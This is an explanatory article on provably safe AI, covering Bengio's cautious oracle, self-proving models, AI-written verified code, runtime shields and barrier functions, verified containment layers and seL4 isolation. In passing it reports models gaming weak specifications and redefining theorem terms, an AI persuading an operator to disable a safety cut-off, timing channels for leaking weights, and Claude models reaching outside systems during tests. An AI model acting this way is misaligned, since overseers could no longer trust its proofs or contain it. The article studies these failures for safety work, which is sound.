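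Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, gives the most ambitious version of the plan about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding before AI overtakes human researchers. In *Returning to ARC*, he points out that researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of random mathematics problem, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. Such an analysis could give a best estimate of how often a network fails, for example once in a billion inputs, based on everything researchers had noticed about it, but it would not set a limit on the failure rate.

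### Acting only when every plausible theory agrees

*Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, by Bengio, addresses uncertainty about the world, whereas ARC's approach addresses uncertainty about a network. When several explanations fit its data equally well, an ordinary network may settle on one and be confidently wrong about a danger. Bengio proposes that the AI keep every plausible explanation, each with a probability, and reject an action if any of them predicts serious harm.

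*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) turns this rule into a bound. As evidence comes in, the probability of the true theory may fall for a while through bad luck. But the chance that it ever drops below δ times its starting value is at most δ. It follows that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds

max [P(theory given the data) × P(harm according to the theory)] / (δ × starting probability of the true theory)

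where the maximum is over all the theories.

Suppose a water company wants to run its pumps harder. Under one theory, the pipes are sound and have a one in ten million chance of bursting. Under another, they have corroded and have a one in two chance. If the corrosion theory has a probability of 1 per cent, multiplying that by its chance of a burst gives 0.005. If δ is 0.05 and the true theory's starting probability is 0.1, the bound is 0.005/(0.05 × 0.1) = 1, so the company should wait. If an inspection then reduces the probability of the corrosion theory to one in a million, the bound falls to one in 10,000.

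Nobody knows the starting probability of the true theory. With an enormous list of theories, each must start with a tiny probability. If the true one started at one in a million, the bound after the inspection would be 10, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. A guardrail that used this bound would have to block actions because of theories that almost nobody believes.

Exact calculation over so many theories is impossible, so Bengio would train a neural network to approximate it. More computation should bring the network's probabilities closer to those that the data support, and in that sense the safety bounds converge. Missing a true theory is far more dangerous than including a false one, which only makes the system too cautious. A missed theory is also hard to notice, because a network that gives a theory almost no probability will hardly ever propose it for checking.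 Bengio suggests having the network at least consider every theory in the scientific literature, so that it misses only theories that people have also missed.

The latest form of the proposal deals with another danger, that the predictor itself might develop goals and lie about harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would train it mostly on statements of the form "someone wrote X", so that it has to work out whether X is true instead of learning to repeat it. Training would reward accurate probabilities on a fixed set of data, and never the effects that a prediction has once somebody acts on it. They prove that

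P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and training can multiply that share by at most C. If R is one in a trillion and C is a thousand, the chance is at most one in a billion.

The inequality does little more than relate the quantities, so the safety case depends on the arguments that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger on many separate questions in a coordinated way. If harm required 40 wrong answers, each with an independent probability of one half, R would be 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. But a single false belief, such as that a certain chemical is harmless, could produce all 40 at once. They reply that nothing in training rewards such a pattern,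 whatever causes it, so it could become common only by accident. That is a fair reason to expect C to be modest, but nobody has measured C or R for a real network.

The guarantee also excludes misuse, one-off honest mistakes, malicious prompts and any agent built on top of the predictor. It measures harm by what the data support, so it can't cover a danger that the data don't reveal. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio leads the research, says the argument is "not an absolute guarantee" and proposes experiments to test its assumptions. If those assumptions held, a developer could state that the chance that training gave a predictor a hidden, dangerous agenda is below one in a billion. So far this is a theory, with no trained model of any size to support it.

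### Answers that come with their own proof

Checking one answer is often easier than establishing anything about the model that produced it. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed *self-proving models*, which give an answer and then prove to a fixed checking program that the answer is correct.

For example, the model gives 12 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60 and adds the equation 12 = 3 × 84 − 4 × 60. The checker confirms that 12 divides both numbers and that the equation is right. Any number that divides both 84 and 60 must also divide the right-hand side, which is 12, so no common divisor can be larger. If the model answered 6, no such equation would exist, because adding and subtracting multiples of 84 and 60 always gives a multiple of 12.

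For harder problems, the checker can ask a series of random questions, which leaves a small chance that a wrong answer gets through. That chance is the same for every input and every model, including a malicious one. Training affects only how often the model convinces the checker. This guarantee is much stronger than average accuracy, and it does not depend on the model's weights or where the inputs come from.

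Self-proving models rely on a checker made by hand, as *Neural Interactive Proofs* notes, so they assume that somebody can write one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers what happens when a person does the checking instead, and has to allow for the person's mistakes. No checker exists for a claim such as "this advice will do no harm." An answer can also pass every check of correctness and still be dangerous, as the prime factors of a bank's encryption key would be.

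Where a checker exists, the guarantee is that every answer the system releases is correct, except with a tiny probability that we can state. Amit and colleagues demonstrated this with a small transformer that computes greatest common divisors, but the checker works the same way for a model of any size. For example, Lean's small kernel checks a frontier model's proof just as it checks a student's.

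## AI-written programs with machine-checked proofs

A self-proving model has to justify each answer separately, but if an AI writes a program and proves it correct, one proof covers every answer the program will ever give. Tegmark and Omohundro want to build safe AI this way, using neural networks to discover algorithms but generally deploying ordinary programs with proofs. An AI could write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) gives the example of Yoshua Bengio discovering a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station. Engineers would ask him to write the algorithm as code and then verify the code, rather than put him on board to steer.

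### Code that carries its own proof

This proposal builds on *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s so that an operating system could safely run programs from strangers at full speed. One of their examples was a packet filter, a small program that inspects each packet of network data and accepts or rejects it. Suppose the system lets a filter read only the bytes in the packet, which are numbered from 0.

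1. The author writes a filter that reads byte 20 if the packet has more than 20 bytes.
2. The system works out from the code what has to be true for the filter to obey the policy. Here, for every length n, if n > 20 then byte 20 exists.
3. The author supplies a proof of that statement, and the system checks it.
4. The system runs the filter without watching what it reads.

If the author left out the length test, the statement to prove would be that byte 20 exists in every packet, which is false for short packets and so has no proof. The system derives the statement from the code it is about to run, so nobody can get an unsafe program accepted by attaching a proof written for a safe one. The eBPF verifier has to find its own argument that a program is safe, whereas here the author finds the proof and the system only checks it.

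Early uses of proof-carrying code covered fairly simple properties, such as never treating a number as a memory address. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs of much more demanding properties, and they divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. People would write the specification, with AI helping to find missing requirements, and AI would do the other steps. In 2023 they considered writing the code and proving it correct the hard parts.

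### How a sorting routine can meet a useless specification

Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list is useless, but it can be proved to meet this specification because an empty list has nothing out of order.

A specification for a sorting program must require that the output be in ascending order and that each number appear equally often in the input and output. Only one output is then correct for each input. If the specification required only that every number in one list appear somewhere in the other, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still satisfy it. That would be a serious fault if the numbers were payments.

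Insertion sort meets this specification. It reads the numbers one at a time and puts each into a new list, just before the first number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. Suppose the new list is in order and contains exactly the numbers read so far. The next number goes after all the smaller ones and before the rest, so the list stays in order and still contains exactly the numbers read. Both properties hold for the empty list at the start, so they hold at the end.

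A program could also sort numbers by trying every order until it finds the right one. It would meet the same specification, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. If speed matters, the specification has to include it.

### What verification cost before AI

For a long time, proofs about realistic programs took years of expert work. The best-known example is seL4, the operating-system kernel whose assumptions the first section described. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished the main proof, which shows that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do what their specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years, while the proof took about 20, including the development of tools. The team estimated that, with those tools, the proof for a similar kernel would take six person-years.

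The other landmark is CompCert, a compiler that translates C into machine code. A compiler error can introduce a fault into a correct program, so Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved that the machine code behaves as the C program requires. By 2009 this had taken about 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq and three person-years. Two years later, researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and other compilers with randomly generated programs, and reported more than 325 bugs in the other compilers. They found no case in which the verified part of CompCert produced wrong code, after six years of processor time.

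Tan (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that published projects often need three to ten lines of proof per line of code. Engineers have therefore reserved formal verification for kernels, compilers, cryptography and other small components where failure is very expensive.

### How well AI writes verified programs

*Vericoding* means having an AI write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications in three languages, Dafny, Verus and Lean. In Dafny, an automated solver fills in the routine steps of a proof. Verus adds proofs to programs written in Rust, a widely used language, and Lean requires more of the proof to be written out. One task is to add two numbers written as lists of binary digits. The result must contain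 only zeros and ones, and its value must equal the sum of the two inputs.

Nine language models each had five attempts at most of the tasks and saw the error messages after each failure. The researchers blocked known ways of cheating, such as telling the proof checker to assume a falsehood.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
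| Rust (Verus) | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

The often-quoted figures come from the last column, so they overstate what any one model could do. Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. The models usually wrote a plausible program but had trouble with the proof. On a separate set of 782 Dafny programs, where the AI only had to complete the proof, the best model's score rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent in 2025.

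By late 2026, AI systems had solved nearly all the tasks in several sets of proof problems. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5 model tools for working in Lean and let it delegate parts of a problem to copies of itself. On the VERINA benchmark, it proved or refuted the required statement in all 189 tasks. Nine models from 2025 had together solved only a quarter of these, though they also had to write the programs. On NTP4VC, a set of 600 proof tasks from industrial software, it settled 597, while earlier systems had solved at most 3 per cent.

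The same researchers then made a harder test from Rust programs, translated into Lean with all the limits of machine arithmetic. For example, an 8-bit number can be at most 255, so a program that adds 200 and 100 in 8 bits fails. A prover has to show that no such failure occurs in any loop, for any permitted input. With half an hour for each statement, the system proved 52.7 per cent of 2,000 statements. The proportion fell to 37.6 per cent for statements about the hardest programs. An AI wrote the statements, so some of the unproved ones may be false.

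Proofs have also become cheap. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested coding agents on 100 proof tasks from existing software projects. Claude Code and Codex solved between 93 and 100 of them without special tools. With Lwin's tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 for $62.

Results are much worse when the AI also has to write the specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on a set of Rust problems where the system starts from a description in words. GPT-5.5 got 5.5 per cent right from start to finish, and the researchers' own system, which uses Claude Opus 4.7, got 7.8 per cent. Newer models would probably do better, but these scores are far below those for proof alone.

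### Finding proofs that people had not found

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro cited a system that could prove 82.6 per cent of a standard collection of theorems that people had already proved. They expected AI to improve quickly, and it has. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. The translation is 13 million lines long, 65 times the length of the original seL4 proof, although AI-written proofs can be wordy.

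Two months later, AI models produced Lean-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture made by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1979. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, called the determinant and the permanent. For the table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, each product takes one number from every row and every column, and the two formulas still differ only in their signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly even for large tables. Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate permanents comparably quickly.

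On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP within four hours of each other. Anthropic's comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's has 440,000 lines, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. For more than forty years, the best lower bound on the number of steps needed for a table with m rows had been around m² log m. The new proofs show that the number of steps eventually exceeds every fixed power of m.

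This removes much of the doubt about whether AI can find difficult proofs. But a software specification can itself be long and hard to check. The statement of VP ≠ VNP needs only a few definitions, and a mathematician can check those without reading the 73,000 lines of proof that follow. The specification of seL4 runs to about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the C code it describes.

### Turning a trained network into a program

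An AI can write a sorting routine from scratch because people have long known how to sort. If only a trained network can do a task, someone has to get the method out of the network first. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the AI could explain its own method in code, as a scientist writes down a law of motion, or that a second AI could study the first one's weights.

Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues reported a first result of the second kind in 2024. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory of what came before, on 62 simple tasks. Their system, MIPS, turned 32 of the networks into correct Python programs. GPT-4 wrote correct programs for 30 of the tasks without access to the networks, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved.

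A network that adds two binary numbers, starting with the last digits, has to store whether to carry a 1. It stores this as real numbers, which in a well-trained network cluster around two points that MIPS can label 0 and 1. Two input digits and one carry have eight combinations, so a table with eight rows describes everything the network does in one step. MIPS then searches for a short formula that fits the table. If the digits are a and b and the carry is c, the program outputs 1 when a + b + c is odd, and carries 1 when a + b + c is at least 2. An engineer can prove that this program adds numbers of any length correctly. The proof would not apply to the network, whose memory might drift on very long inputs, but the program would make the network unnecessary.

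Later work has extracted pieces of language models. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI trained small models in which nearly all the weights are zero, and traced how they perform simple tasks such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, described earlier, took a model the size of GPT-2 and replaced a mechanism for quotation marks with a program. These are single mechanisms, and nobody has come close to extracting a whole language model.

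Tegmark and Omohundro give a reason to think that a complete extraction would lose nothing. Networks learn well because training can improve their weights in small steps, which is not possible with the text of a program. They argue that once training has found a good method, ordinary code can carry it out just as efficiently.

This is convincing for addition, because a short method for it exists. Much of what a language model has learned may have no short form. It includes millions of facts and many subtleties of how people use words, and a program that contained them all might be about as long as the list of weights. A network is already a program in one sense, a huge number of multiplications and additions, so extracting another program from it helps with verification only if the new program has a structure that a proof can use.

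Chess gives some idea of the difficulty. For years the program Stockfish evaluated positions using rules that people had written and tuned. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network that evaluated them better, and they have since removed the hand-written rules. Chess is far simpler than conversation, and programmers had been working on it for 70 years.

Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can export as code. Cats cannot write code, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs. If he is right, a superintelligent AI would be very good at this, and so perhaps easier to control than today's systems.

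Two species are not much evidence for a trend. People also learn to recognise faces and ride bicycles without being able to write down how, and the most intelligent people are not obviously better at explaining it. Even if the conjecture is true, the amount of knowledge that cannot be exported could also grow. Suppose one system can export 10 per cent of its 100 skills, and a later one can export 20 per cent of its 10,000. The exportable share has doubled, but the number of skills that exist only in the network has risen from 90 to 8,000. A company that wanted those skills would still have a reason to deploy the network.

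Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI may need to be about as capable as a person before it can turn most of its own knowledge into code, and that by then it may be too late to start making AI safe. This problem is less serious for jobs that do not need the whole network. For example, Tegmark's group is helping to verify the messaging app Signal, whose algorithms engineers already know.

### Programs that pass without doing the job

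As proofs become easier to produce, more depends on the specification. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing method in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes Dafny programs, and ran it on a standard set of programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the results. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no condition on their output, so Dafny had checked only properties such as whether they always stop. The method's instructions had not asked for such a condition, and the acceptance rate alone does not show that most programs lacked one.

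A specification can also include a condition that is too weak. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes. Their own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11 to 15 per cent of the programs it verified still failed hidden tests. Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of solved tasks and judged about 9 per cent of the specifications too weak. They found that another 15 per cent had been badly translated from another language.

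Training can make a model more likely to exploit weak specifications. Tan rewarded a language model whenever Dafny accepted its program, and the average reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent. Much of the apparent progress came from tasks with weak specifications, where the model had learned to satisfy the wording without solving the problem. After Tan removed such tasks and let the model revise its work, training raised the success rate from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent. The model had not been told to look for loopholes, and a system trying to get unsafe code past the checker would have more reason to look for them. This supports keeping people in charge of specifications.

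An AI can change what a theorem means without changing its wording, by redefining a term it uses. Lwin's example is Lean's term for the greatest element of a set, which properly means that the element belongs to the set and no member exceeds it. If a file redefines the term to require only membership, the theorem looks the same but is much easier to prove. Lwin's software therefore rejects new definitions that alter a statement's meaning, and a second AI reviews each proof without seeing how the first one found it.

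Mathematics has the same problem. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long puzzles such as 3-SAT take to solve. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one it announced. Anthropic relied on AI models to compare its Lean proof with the printed one, which Lean cannot do.

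Engineers can catch a weak specification by testing it on answers known to be right or wrong. For the list 3, 1, 2, a good specification of sorting accepts 1, 2, 3 and rejects the empty list. This catches only the mistakes that somebody thinks to test for. Engineers can also ask for a proof that the specification allows only one output for each input, though that output could still be wrong.

Writing a good specification is still slow, even for experts. Tan notes that when mathematicians formalised a difficult result of Peter Scholze's, a team took a month to state its key theorem in Lean.

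### Errors in the trusted base

The proof checker can be wrong too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a soundness bug in Lean, a fault that can let it accept a proof of something false. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published an account of the bug in August 2026. An AI that searches millions of possible proofs is more likely to stumble on such a fault than a person who writes one proof by hand. Running the same proof through a second, separately written checker gives some protection, because a false proof then has to get past both.

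A proof may also depend on something that nobody has proved. Lean lets programmers leave a gap in a proof, marked with a placeholder, and later proofs can build on the unfinished one. In Lwin's tests, Claude Code with Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks under the benchmark's rules at its higher effort setting, but only 89 of the proofs met a stricter rule that forbids such gaps and any reliance on compiled code that the kernel has not checked. Many of the gaps were already in the projects when the AI started work.

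Most of the documented failures of verified software come from parts that the proof doesn't cover. The errors that the Utah researchers found in CompCert were in its unverified front end and in its description of one processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers and found 16 bugs, some of which made servers crash or return wrong results. Most occurred where verified code met unverified code, for example where a program read a file or received a message. A testing tool they built for those places could detect 13 of the 16.

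## Verified barriers around an unverified AI

Engineers can prove things about the ordinary software and machinery that a large language model's outputs have to pass through, even though nobody can yet prove much about what the model will write. The tank's proof works this way, because its two end rules keep the level safe however the inflow is chosen in between.

But the two rules are crude. At level 97 they shut off the pump, even though an order of 3 units would be safe. A barrier that checks each order before it reaches the pump can interfere less.

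### Backups, shields and barrier functions

Ammann describes pairing an untrusted controller with a simple trusted backup, a design known as the Simplex architecture. The backup has to work differently from the main controller because copies of a learned component tend to share its faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out.

Engineers first work out the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the backup is certain to restore normal operation without breaking a limit. At each step, a monitor predicts where the main controller's command could take the system. The command goes through only if every possible result is in the recoverable set. Otherwise the backup takes over until the system is well within its limits. The backup can therefore always restore normal operation, whatever commands the main controller sends.

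For the tank, the backup could turn the pump off above level 50 and fully on otherwise. This is safe for any starting level from 7 to 100, so that range is the recoverable set. If the level is 97 and the AI orders 4 units, the next level could be 101, so the backup takes over and shuts the pump off. The backup can ignore the price of electricity because it does not have to do everything the main controller does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex.

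Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues tested the design on a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its planned path (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). They sabotaged the main controller by reversing its steering for three seconds. In 4,000 simulated runs where the robot moved exactly as the equations behind the proof assumed, it never strayed more than 98 centimetres from the path. In a more realistic simulator, with slipping wheels and noisy sensors, it strayed by up to 3.3 metres.

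The monitor initially looked one step ahead, a twentieth of a second. When the researchers extended this to ten steps, the robot stayed within 90 centimetres. They chose ten steps by trying several values with ten runs each, so the result in the realistic simulator rests on testing rather than the proof.

A shield checks each action separately and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. Researchers developed shields for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards and may try something dangerous along the way. To build a shield, a program starts with the set of all states that break no rule. It deletes any state in which every available action might lead out of the set, and repeats this until no such states are left. Each remaining state has at least one action that is certain to keep the system in the set, and the shield permits only such actions.

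For the tank, the program deletes nothing, and at level x the shield permits any order u that the pump can deliver with

10 − x ≤ u ≤ 100 − x

At level 97 it permits up to 3 units, and at level 8 it requires at least 2. Now suppose levels are whole numbers and demand could reach 6. Even with the pump fully on, level 7 could fall to 6, so the program deletes 7. It then has to delete 8, which could fall to 7, and so on. Eventually no levels are left, so no shield could protect the tank against that demand.

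If the probabilities are known, a shield can instead permit actions whose risk is below a chosen threshold. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated agent learned to cross slippery ground beside lava. With thresholds of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, it broke the safety rule only a few times. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. A shield can work with any learning method because it filters actions from outside, as *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) notes.

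Listing states is impractical for a machine that moves continuously in many dimensions. A barrier function replaces the list with a formula, h, that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. One version of the condition is that for every state x in which h is not negative, some available action guarantees

h(x′) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x)

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above and the controller takes only such actions, h can shrink towards zero but can never become negative. For the top of the tank, h could be the remaining room, 100 − x. With γ at one half, the level may use up at most half of the remaining room in each step. At level 96 there are 4 units of room, so if the AI orders 5, a filter delivers 2, the nearest order that meets the condition. A second function, x − 7, protects the reserve.

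Jäger and colleagues list several drawbacks of these filters. Finding a valid function for a complicated machine with limited motors is an open problem. Two functions can conflict, and the calculation may not finish in time. Close to a limit, small fluctuations can make the filter switch on and off rapidly, which wears out the machinery.

### Proving that a containment layer works for any AI

In an AI agent, a language model requests actions, such as reading a file, and software carries them out. If every action must pass through this software before it has any effect, the software is a containment layer, and engineers can verify it like any other program. In *Containment Verification*, Royce Moon and Lav Varshney did this for PocketFlow, an agent framework only about 100 lines long.

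The AI is represented in Dafny as a procedure that returns an action but has no code inside. Since no code shows how the procedure chooses, Dafny has to check the surrounding program for every action the procedure could return. PocketFlow allows four kinds of action. The policy requires the agent to read files only inside its workspace, use only tools on an approved list, and stop after a fixed number of steps.

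The proof compares a short specification with a model of how PocketFlow handles requests.

1. Dafny proves that the specification keeps to the policy, whatever actions the AI requests.
2. It proves that the specification and the model of PocketFlow start in matching states.
3. It proves that for every step PocketFlow can take, the specification can take a matching step in response to the same action, and that the two still match afterwards.

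Every run of PocketFlow, however long, therefore matches a run of the specification and so follows the policy. If the AI asks for a file outside its workspace, nothing happens in the matching step of the specification. Dafny then translates the verified code into Python so agents can run on it.

Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs for two example agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents. Dafny accepted every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. Moon and Varshney ran each example twice, once letting the model that wrote the safety property see the agent's code and once hiding the code so that the model could not simply describe what the code already did.

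For the document agent, the model that saw the code produced an empty guarantee. The policy template had a list of tool calls but no list of documents, so the model left the list of tool calls empty, which made the statement "every tool call on the list is approved" trivially true. This specification passed all the automatic checks, including one that plants an error in the proof to see whether Dafny rejects it. The model that could not see the code recorded the documents as tool calls, so its proof restricted which documents the agent could read.

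The theorem assumes that the agent can affect the world only through the containment layer. It does not cover direct calls to the operating system, hardware faults or timing. The guarantee also depends on the permitted actions being narrow. If one of them is "run any command", the proof establishes almost nothing about what the command does. PocketFlow is a tiny framework, and Moon and Varshney leave larger ones such as LangChain for future work. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) also treats the language model as an adversary that might do anything, and its guarantee likewise covers only requests that go through a defined interface.

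Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is true for requests that go through the layer, but a more capable AI may be better at finding a way around it, so the assumption that no such way exists becomes harder to defend.

### Barriers that take account of history

Many useful rules depend on what has already happened. For example, a shop's agent may exchange an item only after the customer has confirmed that exact exchange. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a barrier that checks each request against the current state and a record of earlier events. They proved in Lean that the barrier's decisions always agree with the formal meaning of its rules.

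Researchers wrote 45 rules for simulated customer service at a shop, an airline and a telecoms company, then tested five fairly small language models with and without a barrier that enforced them. The models carried out at least 33 forbidden requests that changed something without the barrier and none with it. This was expected because the same rules define what is forbidden. Task completion is a more informative measure. The models completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without the barrier and 70.9 per cent with it, as long as it told them which rule they had broken. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

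Stricter rules interfered much more with legitimate work. In a second set of tests, attackers gave the agents malicious instructions, and the barrier let the agents only read data. This reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the agents' success rate at legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. In telecoms, where the legitimate tasks rarely involved changing anything, the barrier stopped nearly all direct attacks and the agents did as well as before.

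*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system for agents that can run any command. The system runs each command on a disposable copy of the files, records what the command does, and makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows them. It also tracks confidential data, so if an agent copies a confidential file into a report, the system treats the report as confidential too and blocks its upload.

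On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3 and 5.0 per cent of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks that break no rule about files, networks or privileges. It also excludes interactions with databases and background programs that Tether cannot trace, although it can block those interactions altogether. The Lean proofs cover the policy, but the software that works out what each command did is part of the trusted base, and the researchers checked it by testing.

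### Isolation on seL4

An agent might get around any of these barriers by exploiting a bug in the operating system. The seL4 kernel gives stronger protection. A program running on it can use memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, a token that the kernel controls and programs cannot forge. In 2011 Thomas Sewell and colleagues proved that a program can change only what its capabilities allow.

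Two years later, Toby Murray and colleagues proved that the kernel also prevents leaks when it runs programs on a fixed schedule. Their proof compares two runs that differ only in a secret held by one program. If the capabilities give that program no way to pass information to a second program, directly or through others, the second program receives the same data in both runs. Each step of the kernel preserves this property, so it holds for runs of any length, whatever the programs do. An engineer could therefore put an AI in one compartment and the network connection in another, with a containment layer as the only link between them.

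The comparison covers data but not timing. Programs that share a processor can slow each other down slightly, so one of them could signal to another through the delays. If this channel carried one bit per second, a secret 256-bit key would leak in just over four minutes, while a trillion bytes of model weights would take about 250,000 years. Even if the channel were a thousand times faster, the weights would take 250 years. An isolation proof that ignores timing may therefore protect a model's weights much better than it protects short secrets such as passwords.

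The proofs also do not cover hardware faults. Their assumption that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory needs particular care with AI, because the graphics processors that run large models routinely copy data to and from main memory. *AI Security Priorities* suggests future projects to verify the software that divides up machines in a data centre, verify the network's configuration, and prove a limit on how much data an agent can upload.

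### Chips that run only certified programs

Tegmark and Omohundro would build the barrier into the chip. They call hardware *provably compliant* if it provably meets a formal specification. Their main example is a graphics processor that runs only proof-carrying code. The operating system could record which programs had passed the proof check, so each would need checking only once.

Other rules would limit when and where a program runs. A chip with a protected clock could block a program after the program's expiry date, and a chip with satellite positioning could work only in an approved place. A chip could also require regular digital tokens from a regulator. If each token lasted an hour and nobody could stockpile them, the regulator could shut down every such chip within an hour by no longer issuing tokens.

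Some of the parts exist. Apple and Intel have made processors with protected areas for secret keys and sensitive calculations, and some devices erase their keys when they detect tampering. But these products do not check a proof of what a program will do, and the graphics processor that would do so is still a proposal. Tegmark and Omohundro list much of the necessary theory as open problems, including proofs that a device detects every physically possible attack. They also want sensors with provably valid readings, because otherwise somebody could use a false satellite signal to run a chip outside its approved location.

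*AI Security Priorities* describes a more modest proposal, a device called a secure weight module. It would keep a model's weights in a tamper-resistant case and let people run the model but not copy it. Because the module would do only one job, engineers might be able to verify it formally, which is probably impractical for an ordinary graphics processor with billions of transistors. The full device is probably several years from production. Even with the device in place, somebody could use the model's answers to train an imitation.

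The choice of rule matters as much as the hardware. A chip that required a proof of safe behaviour could not run any of today's large language models, because none has such a proof. Requiring only a regulator's signature and an approved location would let the models run, but would guarantee nothing about what they do.

### Harm that breaks no rule

A barrier can check only what its specification covers. Suppose the AI that runs the tank is also allowed to write to the operator. It reports that the cut-off above 95 is faulty and asks the operator to disconnect it. The message doesn't order any water, so the barrier lets it through. If the operator believes the message and disconnects the cut-off, the barrier no longer protects the tank.

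Sankar and colleagues tested a barrier that checks an agent's requests to use tools but not what it says to people. In customer service and travel, attacks that did harm through the text of the reply succeeded in 41.0 per cent of cases without the barrier and 30.2 per cent with it. In medicine, five kinds of direct attack still had success rates between 21.4 and 37.0 per cent with the barrier. One of them made the agent ignore a patient's allergies, which can do harm through the agent's advice alone.

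Moon and Varshney accept that their method does not cover lies or manipulation, but argue that many of the worst outcomes, such as copying a model's weights, making irreversible payments or tampering with monitoring, require an action that crosses the boundary. This is a good argument for containment when the AI has to act for itself, but a weaker one when the AI can persuade somebody with wider access to act for it.

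A rule that a person must approve each risky action has the same weakness. *Agenra* (2026) describes a system whose verified core checks that an approval exists and that the agent uses it up, but not whether the reviewer judged correctly. *AI Security Priorities* warns that reviewers who face too many requests will tire and approve them automatically. Reviewers may also rely on the AI's own account of what it plans to do.

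### Test environments that were not isolated

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected. The earliest known incident took place in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor the partner that ran the environments knew about the open connection until a review in July.

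Neither report mentions a formal proof of isolation, so the incidents are not failures of verification. But a verified barrier could have had the same gap. If it had let the models run commands on the test machines because those machines were assumed to be isolated, its proof would have remained correct while the connection stayed open. Moon and Varshney's theorem depends on this kind of assumption, and here the assumption was false for months without anyone noticing.

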